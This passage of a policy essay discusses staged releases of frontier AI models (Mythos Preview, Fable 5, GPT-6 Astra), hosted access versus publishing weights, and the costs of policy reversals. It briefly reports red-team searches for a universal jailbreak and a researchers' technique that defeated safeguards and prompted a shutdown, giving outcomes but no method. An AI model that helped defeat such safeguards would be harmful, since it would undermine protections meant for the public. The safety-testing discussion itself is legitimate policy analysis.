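In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Fable 5, less than three months after the first release.

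Anthropic spent the intervening time improving the safeguards. It says outside testers worked for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. The government learned of the Amazon researchers' technique within three days of the public release, which led to the June shutdown. General access revealed a weakness that the earlier testing had evidently missed, while Anthropic could still correct it.

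Anthropic moved only some of the model's abilities to the next stage. In November 2026 it still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, while the public could use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. A developer can therefore release the useful abilities it understands and keep testing the dangerous ones with a smaller group.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed a similar order with Astra but moved much faster. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

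The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that full access went first to a small group that included people responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the limited start also gave the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is a very large model. Companies therefore don't always stage releases to learn about a model's dangers.

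Developers can't learn much in a few days between stages. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a hosted model has a serious flaw, and that users would have a 25 per cent chance of finding such a flaw in any month. If nobody has found one after five days, the chance that it exists is still 29 per cent. That chance falls to 15 per cent after three months without a discovery and to about 1 per cent after a year. These figures cover only flaws that people can find through hosted access.

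#### How hosting changes the deadline

Hosted access also allows a longer trial. If hosting provides 80 per cent of the benefit and avoids 80 per cent as much harm as withholding the model completely, as in the two-period model, withholding only the weights forgoes 2 a month instead of 10. With a 20 per cent probability of a superweapon world, the deadline for publishing the weights moves from 14 months to 38 if the half-life is 12 months, and from 4.7 months to about 13 if it is 4 months. A year of testing would fit within either deadline.

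#### Small corrections and large steps

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) applies reasoning like Dixit's to companies' product releases. In his model, a company's technical standing and reputation fluctuate, and it can respond with a "patch" or a "pivot". A patch is cheap and easy to reverse, such as a small adjustment to an existing AI model. A pivot is expensive and harder to reverse, such as moving to a new base model. The company patches when its position falls to a lower trigger and pivots when it rises to an upper one. Between the triggers it does nothing, so long periods pass between changes.

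Buhai's model covers commercial releases, not open weights, but its distinction between a patch and a pivot is useful for governments too. Adjusting a hosted model's safeguards resembles a patch, and publishing its weights is a more extreme version of a pivot. Officials can let developers make frequent small corrections without a long review, while asking for much stronger evidence before they publish weights.

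His model also predicts that companies will publish fewer test results just before a major release, to avoid unsettling customers' opinions with new information. This prediction is theoretical, and OpenAI did publish some of its findings about Astra two days before the release. But if companies generally behave this way, a government relying on voluntary disclosure would learn least just before the step it most needed to judge, so it would have to require companies to disclose their results.

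### What frequent reversals cost

A government that followed every new piece of evidence would keep changing its policy. If each change cost 60, as in the earlier example, two changes a year would cost 120, as much as the country would gain from a full year of spreading AI in the general-purpose world.

Reversals also affect people who haven't yet bought anything. If the price of ore fluctuated by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the mine's owner should wait for $178 instead of $147 before opening the mine. A foreign company deciding whether to build a data centre around American chips faces a similar choice, but with uncertainty about American policy. Unpredictable rules make buyers wait for a better offer or choose another supplier. Chinese buyers of the H20 and H200 had that reason for caution.

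Refusing to switch would be worse if the evidence had changed substantially. A government can make a switch less disruptive by saying in advance what would prompt it, such as a particular result in a hacking test or a measured fall in the price of smuggled chips. Buyers could then follow the same evidence and prepare. They can't do this with the American framework that Conner describes, because it is unpublished.

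If a government announces in advance the conditions under which it will restrict publishing model weights, developers may publish before the restriction takes effect. China's October draft created that incentive. A government could announce the conditions for relaxing its rules well ahead of time, but introduce a new restriction on publication with little notice and review it soon afterwards. Developers would have less warning, but they could still publish later if the review found the model safe.
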